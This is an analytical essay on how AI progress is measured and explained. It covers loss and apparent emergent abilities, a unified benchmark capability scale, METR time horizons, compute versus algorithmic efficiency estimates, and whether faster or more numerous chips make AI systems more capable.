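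### Lower error and sudden abilities

Loss, a language model's average prediction error, is an incomplete measure of how useful the model is. A small fall in loss could come from better spelling or better reasoning, and only better reasoning would help with a proof. Some researchers also reported "emergent" abilities, which smaller models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly. If abilities appear this way, they are hard to predict from a smooth loss curve.

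Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that the scoring could produce such jumps. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, build on their reasoning. Suppose an answer is T tokens long, counts only if every token is right, and each token is an independent draw. Then

chance of a correct answer = e^(−LT)

where L is the reducible loss per token. The table starts from an illustrative loss of 0.2 and applies Hoffmann's exponent.

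| Training compute | Reducible loss | 1-token answer | 30-token answer | 100-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 82% | 0.2% | 0% |
| 100 times | 0.098 | 91% | 5% | 0.01% |
| 10,000 times | 0.048 | 95% | 24% | 0.8% |
| 1 million times | 0.023 | 98% | 49% | 10% |

The loss falls at a steady rate throughout. Someone who tested only the 100-token answers would see almost no improvement until compute had grown ten-thousandfold, and might then think a new ability had appeared.

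This explains why an ability can seem to appear suddenly, but the jump still matters because a user who needs the whole answer gets nothing from one that is mostly right. The formula also treats every token as equally hard. If a solution depends on one difficult step, the average loss may reveal very little about that step. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) suspect in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that some capabilities follow smooth scaling laws while others are better described by abrupt jumps.

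The formula also predicts much slower progress than benchmark records show. With Hoffmann's exponent, moving from 10 to 90 percent correct would take nearly nine tenfold increases in compute, and cutting errors from one in ten to one in a hundred would take almost four million times the compute. Yet models often go from doing poorly on a benchmark to nearly solving it within a few years. Either predictions of the tokens that matter improve much faster than the average, or most of the gain came from something other than larger training runs of the same kind.

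### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Because benchmarks wear out so quickly, no single one covers the whole period. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined 38 of them into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which also paid for the work, and included Albanie. They assumed that

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

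where c is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. On an imaginary benchmark with d = 2.1 and s = 4, OpenAI's GPT-4, whose capability they put at 1.60, would score 12 percent, and GPT-5, at 2.65, would score 90 percent.

The tests can be joined on one scale because some models have taken more than one of them. If one model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and another has taken the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test connect the other two. A computer then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores. The zero point is arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues set it at the difficulty of an older benchmark, WinoGrande.

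They gave the fit no dates and no compute figures. Even so, the best available capability rose in nearly a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Capability also rose roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

c = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, and b rises as methods improve. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since models in one generation share their methods and data. The average was 0.168, which means that returns are logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 0.39 units. Without better methods, a rise of 0.55 units a year would have required training compute to grow 26-fold a year, several times faster than it did.

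The slope is uncertain, since it ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three generations. A single overall score also omits differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming benchmark than their overall scores predicted, and worse on one that used images.

Epoch AI applies the same method to new results in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and rescales the numbers. According to Epoch AI's pages on the index, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index has risen by about 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, about twice as fast as before April 2024. Ho and colleagues found a similar acceleration in their own data, but their method also detected acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

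### A straight line and an exponential from the same models

The same progress looks very different when measured by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and reported that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In measurements from 2026, the recent doubling time was about four months.

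Ho and colleagues found that a straight-line change in their capability score corresponds to an exponential change in the horizon:

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69c − 4.58)

Each extra 0.19 units doubles the horizon, so a steady gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies it by 7.6 each year. The table compares the results of this conversion with the values in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a quarter.

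| Model | Capability score | Horizon from the formula | Horizon METR measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3 hours | 3.6 hours |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the capability score rose by about two-thirds, while the measured time horizon grew about sixtyfold. Neither ratio measures how much capability improved. Zero on the capability scale is the difficulty of an old benchmark, so "two-thirds more capable" has no meaning. A time horizon has a real zero, but a task that takes a person ten times as long isn't necessarily ten times as hard or as valuable.

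Fogelson and colleagues describe a mechanism that could connect the two kinds of measure. If a task consists of independent steps and a model has probability ε of getting each one wrong, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Raising the model's accuracy on each step from 99 to 99.9 percent therefore increases this horizon tenfold, from about 69 steps to about 693.

The horizon can also be infinite when capability is not. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* points out that AGI would have an infinite horizon, since it could complete tasks of any length that people can. As with Hutter's chess scale, the infinity would come from the unit of measurement.

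METR runs out of suitable tasks well before then. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It gave an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview a time horizon of at least 16 hours. So METR's data can't show whether the exponential trend continued through the rest of 2026, though the ECI kept rising at about its earlier pace.

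### How much of the growth came from compute

A horizon that doubles every four months grows by a factor of eight a year, while training compute, C, has grown by a factor of four to five a year. If the horizon were proportional to C^a, these rates would give an exponent a of between 1.3 and 1.5, and AI capability would appear to be growing faster than even its own training compute.

Benchmark gains over time can't be credited to training compute alone, because methods, data and the time models spend on each problem changed too. A better estimate of compute's effect comes from the test AI Impacts had proposed, which compares models that share a method but differ in size.

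*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares time horizons with compute for Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Across about four orders of magnitude of compute, the horizon grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.45. Combining Ho's capability slope with the conversion to horizons gives an exponent of about 0.6, and the Llama 3.1 models alone give 0.44. These estimates share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

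An exponent of 0.45 is close to the square-root returns described at the start. It makes it possible to separate the contributions:

| What changes | Growth per year | Resulting growth in the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of chips only | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| Training compute, including larger budgets | 4.5 times | 2 times |
| Everything that actually changed | | about 8 times |

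On these figures, better chips alone would double the time horizon every 3.8 years, less than half as fast as the chips improve. This counts against Moravec's claim that capability grows as fast as hardware, at least when capability is measured by time horizon. It also implies that most of the recent growth came from other causes.

The evidence is thin. Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points from two model families, and they estimated most horizons from other benchmarks instead of running METR's tasks. They ran the tasks on the Llama models, but less carefully than METR usually does. The largest models also fell somewhat below the line, which could mean that returns diminish further at larger scales. This was partly because Llama's developers trained every size on the same amount of text, so the largest model had too little data for its size. Adjusting for this improved the fit but didn't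 remove all of the curve.

OpenAI released GPT-5 about six months after GPT-4.5, and Epoch AI says GPT-5 probably used less training compute. Yet Ho and colleagues scored GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65, a gain of about a year's normal progress at the frontier. At their average slope of score against compute, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times GPT-4.5's training compute to get the same gain from scale alone.

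So a developer can make a much better model without a larger training run, though the improvement may still depend on compute used elsewhere. GPT-5 earned its score in a setting that lets it work for longer before answering, which GPT-4.5 doesn't do. A company can also use a great deal of compute on the experiments that lead to a better method, and this isn't counted as part of the final training run. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that recent gains increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, but that more compute for initial training still helps.

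### If compute grows more slowly

If compute pays for the experiments that improve algorithms, slower growth in compute would hold back the algorithms too. Whitfill and colleagues built a forecast on this idea. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and the pace of algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. They fitted it to OpenAI, whose total research compute and time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025. Their model implies that

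future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth / past compute growth)

where each term is an exponential growth rate. If compute growth halves, a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

This is consistent with the exponent of 0.45, which measures only the effect of training a larger model by the same method. The forecast also includes the better methods that extra experiments produce, so its estimate of compute's share of the progress is much higher.

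They combined the formula with OpenAI's 2025 projection of its spending, in which compute grows at roughly its past rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would complete month-long tasks with 50 percent reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them comes after the slowdown begins.

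Results for the largest models in the sample suggested that the returns might also diminish as compute grows. A version of the forecast that allows for this increases the delay in reaching week-long tasks from two years to seven.

The most debatable assumption is that experiments, rather than researchers, limit algorithmic progress. The model therefore excludes the software loop that Eth and Davidson describe, in which AI systems doing research improve AI on a fixed stock of chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth would still cut horizon growth by about 45 percent, compared with 50 without them. But if AI systems could do most of the research, the number of researchers would no longer depend on hiring, and the forecast could be much too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* predicted substantial automation of AI research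 once horizons reached tens of hours, and leading models are now near that range. It also predicted that compute limits would slow horizon growth somewhat, though more investment in algorithms would partly offset this.

The forecast dates are already out of date. If horizons had doubled every seven months from GPT-5's measured level, models would have reached 16 hours around November 2026, but METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in the spring. Such forecasts depend heavily on the doubling time. Reaching month-long tasks from the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 takes about eight doublings, which is 4.8 years at one doubling every 218 days but 2.7 years at one every four months. A slowdown in compute growth could still cause a long delay relative to whichever trend it interrupts.

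### Whether a fixed budget catches up

Diminishing returns should also affect the gap between rich and poor developers. Gundlach and colleagues compared a leading company, whose training budget grows 3.6-fold a year, with a "meek" developer whose budget stays at $1,000. For both, chips improve 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold. With Hoffmann's exponent and a starting run of 10^20 FLOP, their formula gives the following losses.

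| Years | Leader's spending | Loss, fixed budget | Loss, leader | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

The leader pulls ahead for a little over three years, and then the gap shrinks. As the leader approaches the floor of 1.7, extra spending barely improves it, while cheaper computing and better algorithms keep improving the other model. With an older exponent close to Kaplan's, the gap would widen for about ten years before shrinking.

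Evidence from actual models is mixed. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by the price of running them, cheap models moved closer to the best ones on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. When they instead used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed constant or widening. They called the data inconclusive.

They also acknowledged that their argument concerns models that learn from a fixed body of human text. A model can learn only so much from predicting that text, so every model approaches the same limit. They were unsure whether their conclusion would hold for systems that learn by trial and error or from self-generated data, since these can acquire skills that the text doesn't contain.

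Fogelson and colleagues, including all three of the original researchers, later showed that the result depends on the measure. The two developers always converge eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without one, they converge only if it grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which very few useful measures do.

The gap between the same two developers depends on the scale used to measure it. After ten years, the leader spends 340,000 times as much, yet the difference in loss is only 0.09 and falling. On Ho's capability scale, with a slope of 0.168, the leader would be 2.1 units ahead, twice the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and the lead would grow by the same amount every year. With Whitfill's exponent of 0.45, the leader's model would complete tasks about 300 times as long, and that ratio would keep growing exponentially.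 These slopes come from a few model families, so the exact numbers are not very reliable, but whether the gap shrinks or grows on each scale follows from the scale itself.

Convergence also requires that both developers benefit from the same progress in algorithms. If leading companies keep their best methods secret, the smaller developer improves more slowly, though it still eventually catches up on any measure with a limit.

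The right measure depends on the work. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI's code every few hours and cares only whether each piece is correct, so a cheap model will eventually serve almost as well as the best one. The other wants to hand over the longest project that an AI can finish, and will keep having reason to pay for the larger model. In chess, a cheap phone can already defeat the world champion, so a stronger program adds little for anyone who only wants to beat a human. But when two programs play each other, even a small advantage can decide who wins.

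## How much of the progress came from better algorithms

Larger training runs account for only part of the recent growth in AI capability, and much of the rest probably came from better methods. Researchers measure these improvements by how much compute they save. If an old method needs 8 × 10^22 FLOP to reach a given loss and a new one needs 2 × 10^22, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. A developer who adopts it and doubles the compute used for training has eight times the effective compute.

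The gain from a better algorithm can depend on the amount of compute, C. We write the gain as f(C), where the new method with compute C / f(C) performs as well as the old method with compute C. Most researchers have treated f as a constant, but it can vary with the size of the run. Pruning in chess, for example, saves far more work in a deep search than in a shallow one.

### Estimates up to 2023

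*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) compared the gains from better algorithms with those from better hardware in areas including chess, factoring large numbers and machine learning. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that training an image-recognition network to the level of AlexNet, the best of 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Algorithmic efficiency therefore grew 1.7-fold a year. If hardware price-performance grew by half each year, it improved 17-fold over the same period.

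*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute a language model needs to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. People usually round this to a threefold reduction a year. The total reduction between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold.

They made their estimate by fitting a formula to published results for 231 models, assuming that every developer had equally good methods at any given date. Anson Ho, the first author, discusses the problem with this assumption in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Some developers plainly have better methods than others, and Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring this could bias the estimate in either direction. The true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower, which Ho calls potentially "quite a devastating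 rebuttal".

### From 3 to 60 times a year

Current estimates are that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year (Barnett, *The Closing Window*, 2026). Over three years, the compute needed would fall 27-fold at the lower rate and 216,000-fold at the higher one. The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The estimates differ partly because researchers are measuring different things.

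| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | 3 times | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Capability score of leading models |
| Anson Ho's best guess, for Epoch AI | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | All training, including later stages such as reinforcement learning |
| MIRI, median | 16 times | Least compute yet used to reach a given score, 2023 to 2025 |
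| MIRI, weighted average | 60 times | The same, weighted by the author's judgement |

The sixfold estimate uses the capability score that joins many benchmarks, c = k × ln(F) + b, in which better methods raise b. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. With k = 0.168, that is worth as much as multiplying training compute by

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on k. The value from the Llama 2 models alone gives a gain of 4 times a year, and the value from Llama 3.1 gives a gain of 20 times a year.

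Taken at face value, the central figures imply that better methods supplied 54 percent of the yearly rise of 0.55 in the capability score, and larger training runs supplied the other 46 percent. If chips improved by a factor of 1.5 a year, they supplied only about 12 of those 46 percentage points, and bigger budgets and longer runs supplied about 34.

The MIRI figures measure progress in catching up to capability levels that earlier models had already reached. For each level, the author tracked the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them. Catching up can be much easier than reaching a level for the first time, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the capability of a model called BERT with 3 percent of BERT's training compute, not counting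 the compute already spent on BERT itself.

Estimates based on few models can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI notes that a fivefold efficiency gain every month would compound to a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, in a year.

Similar estimates of algorithmic progress may not confirm one another, because they can measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses three estimates of between 3 and 4 times a year and argues that two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running models. The price of running a model of fixed capability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). But those prices also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in what companies charge,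 and extra training that makes models cheaper to run.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes far less of the progress at the frontier to methods. Frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while methods shared across the industry improved efficiency only 7.5-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounted for about four-fifths of the combined gain. Developers also had their own methods, and the compute they needed to reach the same capability differed by up to 61-fold. Below the frontier, however, the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000-fold.

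### Better methods or better data

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency had improved tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models' designs don't differ enough to make that plausible. Ho thinks better data explains much of the difference, and credits the argument to Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Developers have replaced barely filtered web pages with heavily processed text, some of it generated by other models.

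In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public model recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, then trained models on combinations of them with equal amounts of compute, up to 10^19 FLOP. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest data gave a 12-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Using both gave a gain of about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 44-fold.

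The balance may be different in large models. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so it benefits a lot from careful filtering. Patel and Han also think the main value of better recipes was keeping much larger training runs from becoming unstable or impossibly slow, and experiments on small models can't measure that.

### Testing the parts one by one

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the innovations behind the 22,000-fold gain. They began with ablations, changing one part of a small modern transformer back to an older version and measuring how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

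| Modern component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer's calculation instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting the model's numbers | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding, which represents the order of tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside each layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Gundlach and colleagues then compared the complete modern transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network it replaced in language modelling. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient, but multiplying the separate gains gives a predicted figure of 21.7. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse there than in a Model T, so the swap would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

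Adding published estimates for innovations the researchers didn't test, including better data, raised the total to about 76-fold. The gain they were trying to explain was still 290 times larger.

Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared the designs at different scales. To reach a reducible loss of 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer. For the harder target of 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. In their fits, reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers, so the transformer's advantage grows as

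f(C) ∝ C^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ C^0.28

where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C therefore nearly doubles the advantage. The design changes made to transformers after 2017 gave about the same gain at every scale they tested.

The other gain that grows with scale came from using Hoffmann's rule instead of Kaplan's to divide compute between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this gain from Hoffmann's formula and extrapolated everything to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget.

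| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Changes that don't depend on scale | 2.6 times | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 100% |

The first two changes make up 88 percent of the explained gain. This suggests that algorithmic progress came mostly from a few large changes, whereas Genewein and colleagues had described it as mostly an accumulation of many small improvements, with breakthroughs like the transformer playing a smaller part.

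The total rests on a very long extrapolation, however. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. If the difference between the two exponents were 25 percent smaller or larger, the total could be as low as 485 or as high as 35,860, even if the curves' values at 10^16 FLOP stayed the same. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* quotes an earlier figure of 6,930 for the same total. The claim that the two changes supplied most of the gain is more reliable, because it held in all of the team's sensitivity tests. But few researchers have studied how best to scale LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap with transformers.

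### Why hardware and ideas can't be credited separately

On these figures, a transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to match its performance when the LSTM used 10^16 FLOP, and about 350 times less when it used 10^22. Developers could increase this saving just by using more compute, without any further invention. But the extra compute would have improved performance much less if they had kept using LSTMs. How much of the progress one credits to the algorithm and how much to compute therefore depends on which change one counts first.

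The division of progress into 54 percent from methods and 46 percent from compute is doubtful because it assumes that better methods gave the same gains at every scale. Ho and colleagues had to assume this because they lacked the data to test it. If some of the gains grow with compute, part of the progress they credit to methods would not have happened without larger budgets and better chips.

The measured pace of progress also depends on the baseline method. Suppose developers train ever larger models with mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would grow 63 percent a year measured against LSTMs but not at all against ordinary transformers, because they treat the advantage over transformers as a constant factor of 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points to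 research in which this advantage also grows with scale, with estimates of 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP and 20-fold at 10^20.

If compute stopped growing, some of the apparent progress in algorithms would stop too. Using earlier figures from Gundlach's team, Forethought estimated that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months between 2017 and 2025. It would have doubled every 13 months if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, and almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

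### What it takes to find a better method

Researchers also need compute to discover improvements. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used to train two openly published model families, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated how much compute the original experiments used. A quarter of the innovations took negligible compute to develop, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. For the others, the compute used rose 2.5-fold a year. Price-performance improved only 1.3-fold a year, so researchers must also have been spending more.

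The compute needed to develop a new algorithm could still be small. All the experiments in the original transformer paper used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could now perform in 28 hours. Barnett found that about half of the innovations he studied would have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, and about half if no project could use more compute than GPT-2's training did. He concluded that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

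These figures leave out failed experiments and the work of checking that an idea holds up in large models. A University of Chicago team concluded in Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the largest advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. The two accounts are compatible if inventing a method takes little compute but learning its value takes a lot. A small laboratory could have invented the transformer, but in small tests it would have seen only a fraction of the eventual benefit.

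The available hardware also affects which ideas succeed. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits existing hardware and software, even if it isn't better than the alternatives. One of her examples was neural networks, which became practical at scale only after GPUs could run them.

Transformers benefited in the same way. An LSTM reads a text in order, and each step needs the result of the previous one. During training, a transformer can process all the tokens of a text at once. This is a great advantage on chips whose throughput kept growing after their serial speed levelled off. Gundlach's comparison counts only FLOP, so it omits this advantage. Estimates of algorithmic progress therefore cover the methods that current chips run well, and better methods may exist that nobody has pursued because they would need different chips.

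### Progress on a fixed amount of hardware

Models have kept improving even with the same amount of training compute, so algorithmic progress doesn't depend entirely on growing compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does much better on MMLU than GPT-3, released in 2020, although both took the same amount of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that this implies an algorithmic gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The comparison covers only two models and one exam, and it doesn't count any compute that larger models used to prepare the newer one's training data.

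The second problem affects Patel and Han's fixed-compute experiments less, because they used mostly filtered web text and left out the newest ways of generating data. Patel and Han found a gain of 1.57 times a year, which is close to the pace at which chips improve. At about 10^16 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms might have improved only 20-fold in ten years, while hardware that doubles every two years improves 32-fold. So on small fixed compute budgets, algorithms seem to have improved at roughly the same pace as chips. The much higher rates come from larger models, or from developers catching up with capabilities that others had already reached.

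Past progress may also understate what researchers could achieve without more hardware. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers developed methods suited to large runs because their computing budgets were growing. If those budgets stopped growing, they might look harder for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. Barnett's catalogue lends this some support, since many useful innovations needed little compute to develop. But the idea remains untested because no leading company has yet had to work for long on a fixed budget.

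It is harder to find cases where better methods advanced the frontier without more compute. Even GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, was ahead partly because it used more inference compute.

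## Whether thinking faster or longer makes a system more capable

If a trained model can become more capable just by working longer, in the way that helped GPT-5, a general AI would improve whenever its owner bought better computers, even if nobody changed the program.

The owner could use the extra hardware in four ways, three of which roughly match forms of superintelligence that Bostrom described in his 2014 book. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

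| Use of the extra hardware | What the owner gains | Bostrom's nearest form |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same steps sooner | The same answer, earlier | Speed |
| Take more steps on each problem | Possibly a better answer | Speed, if there is a deadline |
| Run more copies | More problems worked on, or more attempts at one | Collective |
| Run a larger model | Possibly a better answer from the same number of steps | Quality |

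With a deadline, running faster and taking more steps have the same effect, because a machine that runs twice as fast can take twice as many steps before time runs out. Without a deadline, a slow machine can take the extra steps and finish later. Running a larger model means replacing the system, since someone has to train the larger model first. Bostrom distinguished speed, collective and quality superintelligence. He thought any of the three could eventually build the others, but that a quality superintelligence could solve problems practically out of reach of the other two.

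According to Genewein and colleagues, digital minds have advantages that grow with computing power. They can think faster, hold more in working memory, make exact copies of themselves, including their memories, and share what they learn. To count as superintelligent by the paper's standard, a system must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years, and do so in about a tenth of the time. Ten thousand experts do 100,000 years of work in ten years, so a single expert-level mind relying on speed alone would have to run 100,000 times as fast as a person to match them in one year.

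### An Einstein 200 times faster

Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) gives a well-known example of how speed could make an AI more capable. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, used about 5 × 10^14 FLOP per second in its championship match, and the Chinese supercomputer TaihuLight could do almost 10^17, about 200 times as much. Alexander imagined an AI as clever as Einstein that ran on AlphaGo's hardware and made one revolutionary discovery every five years. On TaihuLight it would have the same thoughts 200 times as fast. He concluded that it would make a discovery every week, though his figures give one about every nine days.

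This assumes that the AI spends all five years thinking. If some of the time goes on waiting for experiments, Amdahl's law applies.

| Share of the five years that stays at normal speed | Time per discovery |
|---|---|
| None | 9 days |
| 1% | 27 days |
| 10% | 6 months |
| 50% | 2.5 years |

Alexander chose a favourable case, because theoretical physics needs few new experiments. When Einstein worked on general relativity, astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit didn't quite fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had already worked out the geometry he needed. A faster Einstein could have finished the theory sooner, but he would still have had to wait until 1919 for the eclipse that let astronomers measure how the Sun bends starlight. In medicine, as Kelly argued, the wait would be far longer.

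The example also assumes that discoveries keep coming at the same rate. Einstein published special relativity in 1905 and completed general relativity in 1915, but he spent much of his last thirty years searching unsuccessfully for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism. At 200 times normal speed, the fifty years from 1905 to his death would take three months, and the AI would spend more than half of that time stuck. More copies of the same mind might get stuck in the same place. But an AI could move on to other fields and learn from other people's discoveries, so Einstein's career is only a rough guide.

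Alexander's weakest assumption is that an AI thinks proportionally faster on hardware that does more calculations per second. TaihuLight had 40,960 processors, each with a clock rate of 1.45 GHz, which is slower than an ordinary desktop computer. It could do 200 times as many calculations per second as AlphaGo's machines by doing more of them at once, not by doing each one faster. By Alexander's method, the same AI on a site with 1.1 million H100s, the size planned for Colossus 2, would make a revolutionary discovery about every 70 seconds, but adding chips cannot speed up a single chain of thought two-million-fold.

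### Why extra chips run more copies

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. To produce each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often limits how fast a single copy can write. But the model can process all the tokens in a prompt together, which is why today's models can take in several books within seconds, as Genewein and colleagues note.

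Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a useful example because its design is public. Stored at one byte per parameter, it takes up 405 billion bytes. Nvidia's B200, a leading AI chip of 2025, reads about 8 trillion bytes a second, so eight of them need 6.3 milliseconds to read the whole model. If every chip holds a slice of every layer, the chips also have to combine their results twice in each of the 126 layers. Suppose each exchange takes 10 millionths of a second. The time per token, in milliseconds, is then

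time = 50.6 / n + 2.5

where n is the number of chips. The table compares using all of them for one copy with running a separate copy on every eight chips.

| B200 chips | One copy, tokens per second | Separate copies, total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 113 | 113 |
| 16 | 176 | 226 |
| 72 | 310 | 1,017 |
| No limit | about 400 | no limit |

An owner with nine times the chips can run nine copies of the system or make one copy 2.7 times as fast. Beyond that, exchanging data between chips takes up most of the time, and in practice the exchanges get slower as chips are added.

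Hardware that can run one copy of a model can often run hundreds at nearly the same speed, because the copies can share the work of reading the model from memory. Once a chip has read part of the model, it can use that part for many conversations before reading the next. If the model uses 16-bit numbers, generating a token takes about one operation per byte read, while an H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte. About 300 conversations could therefore share each reading in principle, although the memory each conversation needs lowers that number.

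Better chips make each copy of a system faster, but that speed grows more slowly than total capacity. From Nvidia's V100 of 2017 to the B200, memory speed rose about ninefold, or by a factor of 1.3 a year, while 16-bit arithmetic speed rose about eighteenfold.

Designers can also aim for serial speed directly. Cerebras, which makes processors the size of a dinner plate and keeps the model in memory on the processor itself, reported about 2,500 tokens a second for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in May 2025, compared with about 1,000 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the B200's generation. Maverick is also fast because it uses only a small part of its network for each token. People speak at about three tokens a second, so AI can already produce words hundreds of times as fast as a person speaks. If one token does as much work as one spoken word, a speed-up of 200 times over human thought is therefore not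 absurd. But the speed comes from the design of the chip and the model, so buying 200 times as many chips would not produce it.

### What differences between people can show

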